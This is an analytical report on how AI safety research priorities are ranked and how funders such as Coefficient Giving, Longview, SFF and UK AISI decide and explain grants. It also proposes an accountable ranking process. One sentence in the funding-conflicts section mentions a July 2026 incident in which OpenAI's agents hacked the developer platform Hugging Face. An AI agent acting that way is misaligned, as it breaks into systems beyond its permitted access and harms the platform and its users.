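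The omitted areas include every area in five of the 20 categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. A funder who saw only the list of the 15 most promising areas could easily conclude that the experts thought little of privacy research, when hardly any of them had given an opinion on it. Another omitted area is how to prevent AI from concentrating power, a risk that Saeri and colleagues' experts rated among the most severe.

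The survey does less well at reporting reasons. The team asked for comments but summarises them for only four areas, and lists "exploring rationales" as a task for future research. It publishes the spread of opinion only for the areas with the most and least agreement. Building AI systems whose safety people can verify came 45th, with middling averages of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability, but its 12 raters disagreed more than those of any other area. Some evidently thought it was one of the best areas to fund, and others thought it was close to useless. The survey does not explain this disagreement, which a funder would want to understand.

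The security ranking has the opposite problem. Gekker and colleagues give two or three pages of reasons for each priority area but print scores for only 20 of the 68 projects. Anyone whose project is in the other 48 cannot learn whether it narrowly missed the cut or came last.

The published reasons may also differ from the ones that decided the ranking. Workshop participants explained their scores to one another in small groups while a notetaker wrote down what they said. Individual experts supplied the paper's explanations later, drawing on their own knowledge as well as the workshop. Those explanations may be good reasons to do the project, but refuting them would not necessarily refute the reasons participants had for voting for it.

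The cost-effectiveness scores are hard to check too. The tables give each project's importance and final score, but not its effort rating or the number of existing efforts. For a project on auditing AI companies, a reader can divide 36.83 by 1.74 to find that the effort rating times one more than the number of existing efforts was about 21, but can't tell whether the work looked easy, neglected, or a bit of both.

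That auditing project had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, but the team left it out of the table of the ten most cost-effective areas because it was already in the table of the most important ones. The project that came eleventh took its place. An appendix notes the omission, but someone who reads only the summary will wrongly assume that the table shows the ten highest scores.

Saeri and colleagues come closest to publishing everything an outsider would need to check their ranking. They put their data online, reproduce the full scale for judging harm, and name many of the panellists as co-authors. They also print several of the experts' comments on each risk, so readers can see what the experts disagreed about. On the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals, for example, one expert expected any harm to come from "human values imprinted into the model", while others doubted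 that practical precautions would be enough. The team used a language model to summarise the comments between rounds, but they disclosed this and also showed the panellists the original comments.

They have also done more to reach people who do not read academic papers. The study's public website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has interactive results, a narrated version of the paper and a seven-minute overview.

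### How definitions decide the order

Anyone who wants research to prevent serious harm should care about both of the survey's criteria, a problem's importance and its tractability (whether money would help to solve it). But to measure tractability, O'Brien and colleagues had to choose an amount of money and a deadline, and those choices affected which areas ranked highest.

Access control, for example, is research on restricting who can reach a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so that nobody can steal or misuse them. Its four raters gave it an average of 4.75 for importance, which ties for third place among all the ranked areas, but only 2.75 for tractability. Its promise score is therefore 4.75 × 2.75 = 13.1, which puts it 44th.

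The raters might well be right that $10 million over two years would not achieve much. If the question had instead offered $100 million over five years, and each of the four had rated tractability one point higher, access control would have scored 4.75 × 3.75 = 17.8, enough for eleventh place in the printed list. A bigger budget would also have helped other areas, so access control might not have risen that far. Still, its position depends on a budget that the organisers chose and the experts had no say in.

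Technical knowledge cannot show that $10 million over two years is the right budget, because setting the figure requires a value judgement about how much quick, cheap progress matters compared with slow, expensive progress. A small foundation that wants results soon might think the budget ideal. A government with far more money could reasonably care more about problems that take a decade to solve, and a person who will be affected by AI in 2040 might agree.

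O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may have disadvantaged long-term research costing more than $10 million, and say they wanted to give funders practical advice on where a bit more money would help soon. They also list separately the areas that scored much higher on importance than on tractability, with access control at the top, and suggest that governments spend larger sums on them. This largely answers the complaint for anyone who reads the whole paper, but a funder who copies only the top 15 will miss both the explanation and the second list.

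The security ranking depends on a less obvious choice. Before averaging the importance scores, Gekker and colleagues replaced them with new numbers:

| Score given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score counted | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

If one project gets a 4 from all ten experts and another gets two 5s and eight 3s, the first wins on the original scale by 4.0 to 3.4. On the new scale, the first scores 10 and the second scores (2 × 100 + 8 × 1) ÷ 10 = 20.8, about twice as high, even though most of the experts considered the second project middling.

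Replacing the scores with new numbers may be reasonable. The best security projects could be worth ten times as much as good ones, and a plain average would treat a 5 as only a quarter better than a 4. The team says the new numbers follow the descriptions in the scoring guide participants used. But its account of the method does not include the guide, so outsiders cannot judge whether participants meant a 5 to count for so much.

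The new scale also gives each participant a lot of influence. If all 14 scored a project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by 90 ÷ 14, or about 6.4 points. First and tenth place on importance are only 11.7 points apart, so two such changes could move the tenth project to first. Tenth and eleventh place are about two points apart, so one change could move the eleventh project into the top ten. Gekker and colleagues warn that the scale may amplify extreme ratings, and they publish the spread of scores on both scales for the 20 projects. They do not show what the ranking would have been without the new scale.

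The choice between importance and cost-effectiveness matters even more. An online collection of security guidance ranked highest for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 2.29, but its importance score of 8.75 was the lowest of the 20. The project ranked highest for importance was a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, which scored 46.89 for importance and 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. Publishing both lists was a good decision because it lets readers choose between them.

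In the Delphi study, the difficult definition is "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues wanted to compare different kinds of harm, so they described each level of severity in ten ways, including deaths, financial losses, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Taken literally, these thresholds equate one life with $100,000. The thresholds for severe harm, 100 deaths or $10 billion, equate one life with $100 million, a thousand times as much.

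The numbers can affect the ranking, because a lower financial threshold makes it easier for risks that mostly cost money to count as catastrophic alongside risks that mostly kill people. Neither team was trying to put a price on life, and Saeri and colleagues say that the descriptions at each level might not be equivalent. The team originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it tenfold after six people tested the questionnaire, partly because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The testers worked in AI research, policy and industry, and were well placed to judge existing losses, but they had no special authority on how many deaths are as bad as a given financial loss.

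The scale also did not cover harm to animals or AI systems. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, and many experts were unsure how to rate it. The team left this risk out of the main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings as evidence that the subject is unimportant.

The Delphi study's main limitation for someone choosing research is that it ranks dangers. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was or which precautions would work. A funder could accept that concentration of power is one of the worst risks and still not know whether any research project would reduce it. The ranking also depends on the question asked. When all the experts were asked to name the three risks that most concerned them, relying too heavily on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth for severity.

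### Who did the scoring

Only three people rated the importance of the survey's top area, and four rated its tractability. If a fourth person had given it a neutral 3 for importance, its average would have dropped from 5 to 4.5 and it would have tied for fourth place. Eight of the 15 areas on the main list had no more than four ratings on either question, far below the 45 to 55 scorers needed for a very stable CHNRI ranking. The survey and CHNRI use different methods, but small differences in the areas' survey scores should not influence grants.

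Different people also rated different parts of the survey. Respondents chose their own categories, so specialists in each field rated that field. If one group rated more generously than the others, its areas would have ranked higher. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate only what they knew, which is reasonable for such technical questions, but the survey was anonymous, so the team could not check whether respondents favoured their own work.

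Most respondents had similar training as well. Of those who answered questions about themselves, 84 percent named machine learning or computer science as their main field and 7 percent named public policy or governance. Only one of them worked mainly for a government, although the survey includes a good deal of advice for governments.

The main concern with the security ranking is a conflict of interest. Irregular sells testing, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. Its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, wrote some of the priority sections and reviewed the others, and two of the paper's authors co-founded the company and own shares in it. Another author co-founded a start-up whose products match some of the recommendations. The collection of guidance had the highest cost-effectiveness score, followed by auditing protocols and specifications for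 testing by simulated attack. The paper's disclosure statement lists the protocols and specifications as closely aligned with what Irregular sells.

This does not show that anyone rigged the result. The importance scores came from workshop participants, and people who found a company to do security audits presumably believe audits are valuable. The authors also handled the conflict better than many would have. They describe it in detail at the front of the paper and gave the full statement to independent reviewers with no financial stake in the recommendations. The reviewers had to consider whether the method could systematically favour the authors with a commercial interest.

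Disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful, but they also need the missing effort ratings and counts to check the scores. The counts required judgement, because the two researchers had to decide which existing efforts were large enough to include. Counting one effort instead of none would halve a project's cost-effectiveness. The paper does not state whether either researcher worked for Irregular. Publishing the counts would let a sceptic see whether the scores for auditing and testing depended on a doubtful decision.

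*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the announcement on Irregular's website, mentions that the company works with AI companies and governments but does not repeat the paper's disclosure. Someone who read only the announcement would not learn that Irregular could profit if people follow the recommendations.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, and two of the co-authors list the bank as their employer. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. The five people who ran the study, who did not include the co-authors from the bank, declare no competing interests. The data are also published, which makes it harder for anyone to distort the results unnoticed. The conflict seems much milder than Irregular's, because a bank does not obviously gain when one AI risk ranks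 above another. It would still be useful to know whether the bank asked for any changes to the design.

The more serious gap is the absence of the public. The Delphi experts judged that the people most vulnerable to AI risks are users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees subject to AI decisions. But panel members needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The published breakdown of the panel covers universities, companies, governments and other organisations, with no category for the public. About 79 percent of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America, and two people came from Africa.

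Some panellists spoke up for people who were not on the panel. One argued that the list of people who might be harmed should include a category for those refused a loan or a job because of a biased AI system. Others may work for organisations that represent consumers or workers. But nobody joined the panel to represent these groups, and the groups could not choose who would speak for them.

Daniels and Sabin do not require public participation, so they would not fail the study for leaving the public out. It also makes sense to ask specialists how likely a cyberattack is. The case for including the public is strongest for the severity scale, where the team had to decide how loss of privacy compares with loss of life. Saeri and colleagues found that the public has the most to lose, which gave them a good reason to ask some members of the public how they would compare these harms.

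The other two exercises did little better. Three of the 14 workshop participants came from civil society, and the survey included no members of the public. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this as a weakness and recommend that future surveys use workshops or public polls to bring in other views.

### What happens when someone finds a mistake

Each of the three papers contains at least one apparent slip, and these offer a simple test of the revision and appeals condition.

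The most important discrepancy is in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues say that an area had to average at least 4 on both importance and tractability to appear on the list of the 15 most promising, but two areas on the list scored lower on tractability. Research on safety when several AI systems interact averaged 3.86, and research on how language models reason averaged 3.5.

In the full results, exactly 15 areas meet the stated rule, but they are not the 15 on the list. The list omits two that qualify: research on communication and transparency between AI systems, which came 16th by promise score, and research on accommodating people with different values, which came 19th. The text also describes research on evaluation methods as the 12th highest area. It would be 12th if the team had applied the rule, but the table puts it 14th. Perhaps the team wrote some of the text from one version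 of the list and printed another.

Someone who works on accommodating different values therefore has a strong complaint, because under the survey's rule her area should be among the 15 that the authors recommend to funders. The authors could reply that they dropped the rule, but then they should delete the sentence that states it.

The survey's other error is in its response rate, which it gives as 10.6 percent, although 53 out of 515 is 10.3 percent. The higher figure would be right for 500 invitations. No decision depends on the difference, and a one-line erratum would correct it.

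In January 2026, the paper's public record still listed only the original version, dated 27 May 2025, so no corrected version had appeared there in more than seven months. The listing for a 2025 machine-learning conference version, also called *Expert Survey*, has a slightly different subtitle but gives the same numbers of experts (53) and areas (105).

The authors may never have heard about either slip, so it would be unfair to accuse them of ignoring complaints. They invite readers to send feedback and suggestions, but they do not say who will consider a complaint, how long that will take or whether they will publish an answer.

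People who want to add a topic are in a similar position. The questionnaire asked whether any important areas were missing, and respondents suggested 16, but too late for anyone to score them. O'Brien and colleagues say that future respondents should be able to add areas. They have considered a continuously updated version of the survey but have not committed to producing it.

Gekker and colleagues contradict themselves about how they arrived at 18 priority areas. They write that two projects were in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness, but their tables show only one, and a few lines later they describe the other as eleventh for importance. The tables must be right, because the total comes to 18 only if the two lists share one project. Two lists of ten with one project in common contain 19 different projects. Merging three of them into one leaves 17, and adding the project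 that came eleventh for cost-effectiveness makes 18. With two projects in common, the total would have been 17.

This slip did not affect which areas made the list, but it will confuse anyone trying to follow the selection. The paper gives an email address for its corresponding author, and Irregular's announcement gives a general one. The team calls the agenda a "living" draft, which suggests that they intend to revise it, but they do not say when or what would prompt a revision.

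The Delphi study is inconsistent about when experts have reached consensus on who is vulnerable or responsible. Both versions of the rule require at least 90 percent of ratings to be within one point of the median. In the main text, more than 60 percent must also be exactly on the median, but the threshold in a supplement is more than 50 percent. This difference could change which findings count as consensus. Because the data are public, readers can apply both rules and check whether the difference matters without waiting for the authors to reply.

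The Delphi study also let panellists change their scores in the second and third rounds after reading one another's arguments, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. This probably removed some misunderstandings before publication, but it doesn't give people outside the panel a way to challenge a bad argument they find in the results.

Research priorities in this field can be revised as the evidence changes. Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates a list of research problems from an international meeting in April 2025. The organisers held a second meeting in May 2026 and revised the list to reflect the past year's developments, such as the growing use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A repeat meeting prevents old priorities from lasting indefinitely, although it is not an appeal. Revision matters because the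 subject moves so quickly. O'Brien and colleagues noted in their report that new problems had appeared since their survey closed in early 2025.

### Who checks the rankings

Only the security ranking describes an outside check on its process. RAND's independent reviewers had to assess whether the evidence supported the recommendations and whether the authors' interests had affected them. This is a stronger check than most of the health exercises in earlier studies had.

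It still falls well short of the enforcement condition. The disclosure statement describes what the reviewers had to consider but not what they concluded, so readers have to trust that the authors dealt with any objections. The reviewers either missed the contradiction about the 18 priority areas or did not insist on a correction. Their work ended when the paper came out, and nobody is responsible for making sure that the team answers later complaints.

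O'Brien and colleagues thank many people for comments on their survey, none of whom could have required a change. The bank that paid for the Delphi study had the most leverage over it, but a funder's review is not independent. Open data partly substitute for independent review. Any competent statistician can rerun the analysis and publish a different answer, though Saeri and colleagues would not have to respond.

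## Checking the funders of AI safety research

Most of the money for AI safety research outside the AI companies comes from a few charitable funders, whose staff decide who gets it. The three teams behind the rankings cannot award grants.

### Who has the money

The largest funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, and it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. It gave $160 million in a single grant to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

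The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a new funder. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Only part of this money is for AI safety research, because the programme also covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people.

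Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025. At its pace in the first half of 2026, it would direct about $350 million that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, planned to give $20 million to $40 million.

Public programmes are much smaller. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has £27 million from governments, charities and companies, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

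Rough public estimates for the charitable funders, including several smaller ones, add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of that, and it, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation together account for about nine-tenths. These shares are approximate because funders sometimes give through one another and the Longview figure assumes that it kept giving at the same pace.

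Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, does not expect it to dominate philanthropy. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation with Rob Reich, he points out that in 2025 it was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation. That comparison does not help a rejected alignment researcher, who needs another funder of alignment research. If large funders owe the public a fuller account of their decisions because of their power over a field, Coefficient Giving owes the fullest account of any AI safety funder.

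### What outsiders can learn

UK AISI explains its selection process most clearly. It received more than 800 applications, assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. It helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. UK AISI funded 60 and published the list.

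An applicant therefore had at most a 7.5 percent chance of success at the start, but about a 59 percent chance once shortlisted. More than nine in ten of the unsuccessful applicants were rejected at the first stage, before the in-depth expert review. An appeals process that covered only full proposals would exclude nearly all of them.

Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants and sometimes names the staff who recommended them. For example, it reports that Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and it mentions the lab's record of pioneering research agendas. That record is a relevant reason for the grant, but it does not explain why $70 million was better than $40 million, or what else the money could have funded.

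It has also published criteria for some open calls. Its call for AI governance proposals listed six, including track record and cost-effectiveness, which staff would weigh "holistically". It later closed that call, partly to give staff more time to design new organisations and find people to run them.

Accountability is harder when a grantmaker approaches one possible founder directly. Applicants rejected in a closed call at least know that they lost, but here the other people who could have done the job never hear of it. Nobody can then appeal the funder's choice of one person and one idea over others.

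Rejected applicants may not learn much about why they lost. In a 2025 letter rejecting a Washington advocacy group, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and lobbying record. It gave no scores and did not explain what record would have been good enough. Longview told the same group only that it had more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. Open Philanthropy's reasons were more useful than a form rejection, but the group still could not compare itself with the organisations that were funded. One group's letters may not be typical.

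Funders may reject some proposals for reasons unrelated to quality. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing good proposals, and describes staff time as the main limit on its work. A fair-minded applicant could accept that nobody was free to investigate her proposal. If the funder does not tell her this, she may abandon a good project because she thinks an expert found it weak.

Longview has published the questions it considers and includes numerical predictions in its recommendations to donors. This may help donors choose well, but it does not meet the publicity condition if the people affected never see the reasons.

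The OpenAI Foundation is much more open about its community fund than about its AI resilience programme. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026), published on 1 October, names 163 nonprofits sharing $50 million and gives the fund's three priorities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that, in the fund's first round, outside advisers reviewed more than 3,000 applications before the board decided. In late September, the foundation's home page still listed Zaremba's article as the latest news on AI resilience. That article names four areas of work but no grantees or selection criteria. There may be good reasons to keep some biosecurity grants confidential, but they would not justify secrecy about the whole programme.

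### Who judges and who can object

SFF has an unusual way of combining expert opinions. It recruits several "recommenders", who estimate how valuable each additional sum would be to each applicant. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to allocate and gives these values:

| Applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1 |

The first $100,000 goes to A, the next to B and the last to A, because 6 is more than 5. An ordinary ranking would show only that A came first. SFF repeats this with the other recommenders, and the donors decide how much money to distribute according to each recommender's judgement.

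The method shows how a judgement becomes a grant, but the people making the judgements still need to give reasons for their numbers. SFF gives applicants anonymous comments and has allowed one round of follow-up questions. This seems to be the closest any of these funders comes to offering an appeal, though applicants are still talking to the people who judged them.

None of the five funders appears to have a public appeals process. Applicants can often apply again or approach someone else, but neither option lets them appeal the original decision.

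Outsiders also have little power to enforce the other conditions. Coefficient Giving's donors and board could demand published reasons. American private foundations must name their grantees in annual tax returns, but the law does not require them to explain why they refused anyone. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He could press for better explanations, but he would be one of the people responsible for the grants.

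UK AISI is more open to outside scrutiny because it is part of a government department. People can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act, although exemptions apply, and Parliament can question ministers about it. Neither route gives rejected applicants a way to have their applications reconsidered.

The verdicts below rest on what the funders disclose, and a funder may follow better procedures in private.

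| Funder | Publicity | Relevance | Revision and appeals | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Partly met: many grants, few full reasons | Partly met: sensible stated reasons, but financial ties to AI | Not met | Not met |
| Longview | Mostly not met: donors get fuller reasons than the public | Hard to judge | Not met | Not met |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Mostly not met: four broad areas | Hard to judge without criteria | Not met | Not met |
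| SFF | Partly met: grants public, comments for applicants | Partly met: depends on each recommender's reasons | Mostly not met: questions but no independent review | Not met |
| UK AISI | Mostly met, except for reasons behind individual refusals | Mostly met, though AI companies help to pay | Not met | Partly met through general public oversight |

### Whether rankings guide any of this

There seems to be no public evidence that any of the five funders used the expert rankings by O'Brien, Gekker or Saeri and their colleagues to choose grants. Staff may have read the rankings and been influenced by them without citing them. But a funder that relied on a ranking could easily have cited it to explain its choices, and none of these funders' accounts cites one.

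The survey by O'Brien and colleagues also came too late to shape the large call for technical research that Open Philanthropy issued in early 2025. The call included a guide to 21 research directions and about a hundred example projects, and the survey came out that May. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the call helped raise technical grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The survey could still have affected later decisions about individual proposals.

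An assessor might look for overlap between a ranking's top areas and a funder's later grants. Overlap alone would be weak evidence that the ranking influenced the funder, because experts and grantmakers read the same papers and often know one another. The evidence would be stronger if the funder changed its plans after the ranking appeared and explained why.

Without such evidence, the claim that these rankings guide funders is unsupported. Few grants seem to depend on them, so their faults have probably done less damage than they could have. But this also means that funders cannot use the rankings to show that their grants are legitimate. As with the British charities that Staley and Hanley studied, the decisions that need explaining are those of the people who approve the grants.

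Funders do use experts' judgements in other ways. UK AISI's reviewers assess proposals, and SFF's recommenders assign numerical values to applicants. These judgements directly affect who gets money, so an assessor with limited time should examine them before any published ranking of topics.

### The case for discretion

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defended its freedom to make unusual choices in the essay *Hits-based Giving* (2016). He compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He argued that a funder seeking such successes should not insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert approval. He also wanted few people to make each decision, because he thought a compromise between many people was likely to be defensible but unlikely to be extraordinary. He did not expect to be able to justify every decision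 fully in writing, and worried that trying to would distort the decisions.

Coefficient Giving still takes this approach. Berger told Reich that perhaps 1 percent of its bets might produce the value of the whole portfolio. His letter gives the example of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students, and a committee that required a track record would probably have rejected it. It now takes several groups a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

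Speed is a further reason. Many people at Coefficient Giving think AI could transform the world within a few years. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute. NICE allows more than 12 days for lodging an appeal.

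There are also few people to do the work. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated AI safety grants full-time in early 2026. Dividing $1.8 billion among them gives $30 million to $60 million each. Answering complaints would leave them less time to find the next program like MATS.

These are good reasons for letting a small group decide quickly, but weaker reasons for leaving outsiders without an explanation. When Coefficient Giving hired Lewis Bollard to lead its farm animal welfare work in 2015, it wrote publicly that he might be too inexperienced. It also published a write-up of an early grant to housing campaigners that looked unlikely to succeed. Berger now presents both decisions as successes, so they are not a fair sample of the risks it has taken, but they show that a funder can be open about a risk and still take it.

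A published call can also be quick. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invites proposals for about $10 million in grants and has sections on what the foundation looks for and what it will not fund. The foundation promises a first reply within four weeks and expects to make final decisions within eight.

Candour about people is harder to protect. If a grantmaker thinks a founder is brilliant but cannot manage staff, and has to publish her assessment, she will either hurt the founder or write something bland. She could instead publish her reasons for choosing the project and share her doubts with the founder alone. Some grantees also want privacy. In a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants up to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues noted that 52 grantees had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which were worth $1.41 million, about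 a ninth of the total.

Hits-based giving also makes it harder to judge a funder by its results. Suppose each grant one funder makes has a 1 percent chance of being a hit, while a better funder's grants each have a 2 percent chance. After 100 grants each, the first has a 37 percent chance of having no hits, and the second has a 13 percent chance. The worse funder will have at least as many hits as the better one about 39 percent of the time. Outsiders can learn so little from these results that they have more need to see the funder's reasoning, including what it thought could go wrong.

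Appeals would take staff time, but perhaps less than funders fear. If 7 percent of the 740 or so unsuccessful UK AISI applicants appealed, the institute would have about 52 appeals. At half a day each, they would take one person a little over five weeks. The 7 percent comes from NICE, and grant applicants might well appeal more often. But a funder short of staff rather than money can correct a mistake without taking a grant away from another applicant.

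### The case for accountability

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the study of threats to humanity's survival for relying on a narrow set of beliefs about technology, the value of future lives and what counts as a good future. They argued that the people who hold these beliefs are a small, unrepresentative minority, while the risks concern everyone. They wanted the field to become more diverse and judge risk more democratically.

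When Cremer and Kemp released the paper, they wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it because they feared funders would withdraw support. Cremer and Kemp called for funding decisions to be transparent, for more people to have control over the money, and for large funders to be broken up. Much of that money came from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.

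The colleagues' fear does not show that any funder would have punished the critics. But researchers may keep quiet even if a funder would have welcomed their criticism, because they cannot be sure of that and have few other sources of income. Appealing to the grantmaker who refused them, or to one of that grantmaker's colleagues, will not remove this worry, so they need to be able to complain to someone who has no say over their next grant.

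Cremer and Kemp ask for more than Daniels and Sabin do, since accountability for reasonableness requires neither public control nor smaller funders. Splitting up a large funder would give rejected applicants a second chance only if the new funders thought differently from each other. Two funders that hired from the same small group might make the same mistakes and create twice the paperwork.

Berger objects that requiring public justification for private giving leaves too little room for individual freedom. He also argues that philanthropy can help people whom elections and markets neglect, such as children abroad who need a malaria vaccine. Reich replies, as in *Just Giving*, that large gifts are an exercise of power. Berger's example gives Reich some support, because children who cannot vote in American elections have no vote over Coefficient Giving either. The same is true of the future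 people whom AI safety research is meant to protect, so someone else has to be able to ask for reasons on behalf of both groups.

### Donors who profit from AI

Many of the donors have a financial interest in the companies whose risks they pay researchers to study. When Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as one of the others. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, which now funds AI safety as Macroscopic Ventures, also invested. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz remain heavily exposed to AI. Coefficient Giving has AI investments of its own, and Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that some of the proceeds will pay for malaria nets. This is generous, but Coefficient Giving still has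 a reason to want those investments to do well.

New donors may strengthen these ties. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives, though Berger told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The OpenAI Foundation's tie is more direct. Zaremba wants to support independent institutions that evaluate model safety, but if a grantee found a serious fault in an OpenAI model, the foundation's own endowment could lose value.

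The UK programme has a milder version of the problem. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it. OpenAI says it supported the programme partly because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals, so it probably had little chance to influence those reviews. Later rounds will need a clear rule that keeps companies out of the selection of proposals.

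Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on AI companies' valuations. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, relies on large grants from Coefficient Giving. A fall in AI shares could leave investigators short of money even if nobody intended to silence them.

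None of this shows that a donor's investments changed a grant. Some of these donors invested in AI companies because they cared about safety, and they have paid for research that could embarrass those companies. But an outsider cannot tell a sound refusal from a self-interested one. If a funder turns down a study of whether governments should halt the training of the largest models, it might doubt the researchers' methods or want to protect its investments, and it could send the same short letter in either case.

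Karnofsky was relaxed about conflicts of interest in his essay, because the people who know most about a small field tend to know one another. That is a fair reason not to ban every connection. Berger, for example, praises MATS in his letter and discloses in a footnote that his wife joined its staff. A funder should be at least as open about its donors' holdings in AI companies, and someone without such holdings should decide on grants that could affect the value of those holdings.

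### What grant databases can show

Outsiders have begun to gather some of the information that funders leave scattered. Manifund, a platform for making grants in public, runs a database called Trace, which had recorded $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and over 4,500 grants at launch. Trace draws on funders' websites, tax returns and recipients' disclosures, and anyone can download the data.

Trace makes it much easier to see how concentrated the field is and who has funded whom. Readers should treat its totals with some care, because AI assigns most of the subject labels and Manifund adds its best guesses for funders that do not report. Someone comparing two topics should check the individual grants before relying on the labels.

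Even a complete list of grants would omit the proposals a funder rejected. Suppose a database shows 40 grants for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and two for preventing AI from concentrating power. The funder might have accepted 40 of 400 proposals on interpretability and both of the two it received on power. Or it might have rejected 50 good proposals on power. The list of grants would be the same in either case, but the first calls for more applicants who work on power and the second for the funder to explain its rejections.

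Funders could fix much of this without naming rejected applicants. They could publish the number of proposals on each topic, the amount requested and the most common reasons for refusal. Bergal and colleagues did part of this by reporting that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4 percent of applications, or 50 percent after excluding those it rejected at first glance. A breakdown by topic would have been more useful to people whose field was repeatedly refused funding.

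Manifund's own grant pages also include reasons. Its "regrantors", people it entrusts with money to give away, often explain their choices beside each grant. The page for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and a conference venue, shows $135,000 from four regrantors. One of them, Lauren Mangla, gave $50,000 partly because she thought Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders. Readers can check that claim and dispute it. But Manifund moved only about $6 million in 2025, and a funder approving $160 million at a time has far more to explain.

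## How to run an AI safety ranking that would meet the conditions

A funder could answer many of the complaints about rankings and grants by commissioning its own ranking and committing in advance to how it will use the results. The proposal below has eight steps. Organisers have mostly tried these separately, and nobody seems to have run all eight together for AI safety.

Each step uses the example of an invented foundation that has $20 million for AI safety research and twelve weeks to choose topics. Two staff members work on the ranking full-time, for a total of 120 working days.

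| Step | Dates in 2027 | Outsiders involved | Staff days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and the funder | 5–9 April | None | 6 |
| 2. Publish a draft list of topics | 16 April, with proposals until 30 April | Anyone with a topic to propose | 20 |
| 3. Choose criteria and weights | 8–9 May and 15–16 May | 24 members of the public | 30 |
| 4. Score the topics | 10–21 May | 48 experts | 15 |
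| 5. Publish scores, reasons and dissent | 28 May | One security reviewer | 15 |
| 6. Hear challenges | 28 May–11 June | Three reviewers | 16 |
| 7. Publish a revised list | 18 June | None | 8 |
| 8. Reply in writing | 25 June | None | 10 |

The foundation pays about $150,000 for the public panel, $800 to each expert, and $1,000 a day to the reviewers. The reviewers who hear challenges work four days each, and the security reviewer works five. These payments total about $205,000. Staff time at $600 a day raises the total to about $277,000, or 1.4 percent of the $20 million. That seems proportionate to the stakes, as WHO recommends.

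### Naming the decision and listing the topics

The foundation first publishes a page stating how much money is available, who will approve the grants and what the ranking will change. It could promise to follow the ranking exactly, which would give people a strong reason to take part but might force it to fund work it thinks is a mistake. Or it could treat the ranking as advice, but then participants would not know whether their work had affected the grants.

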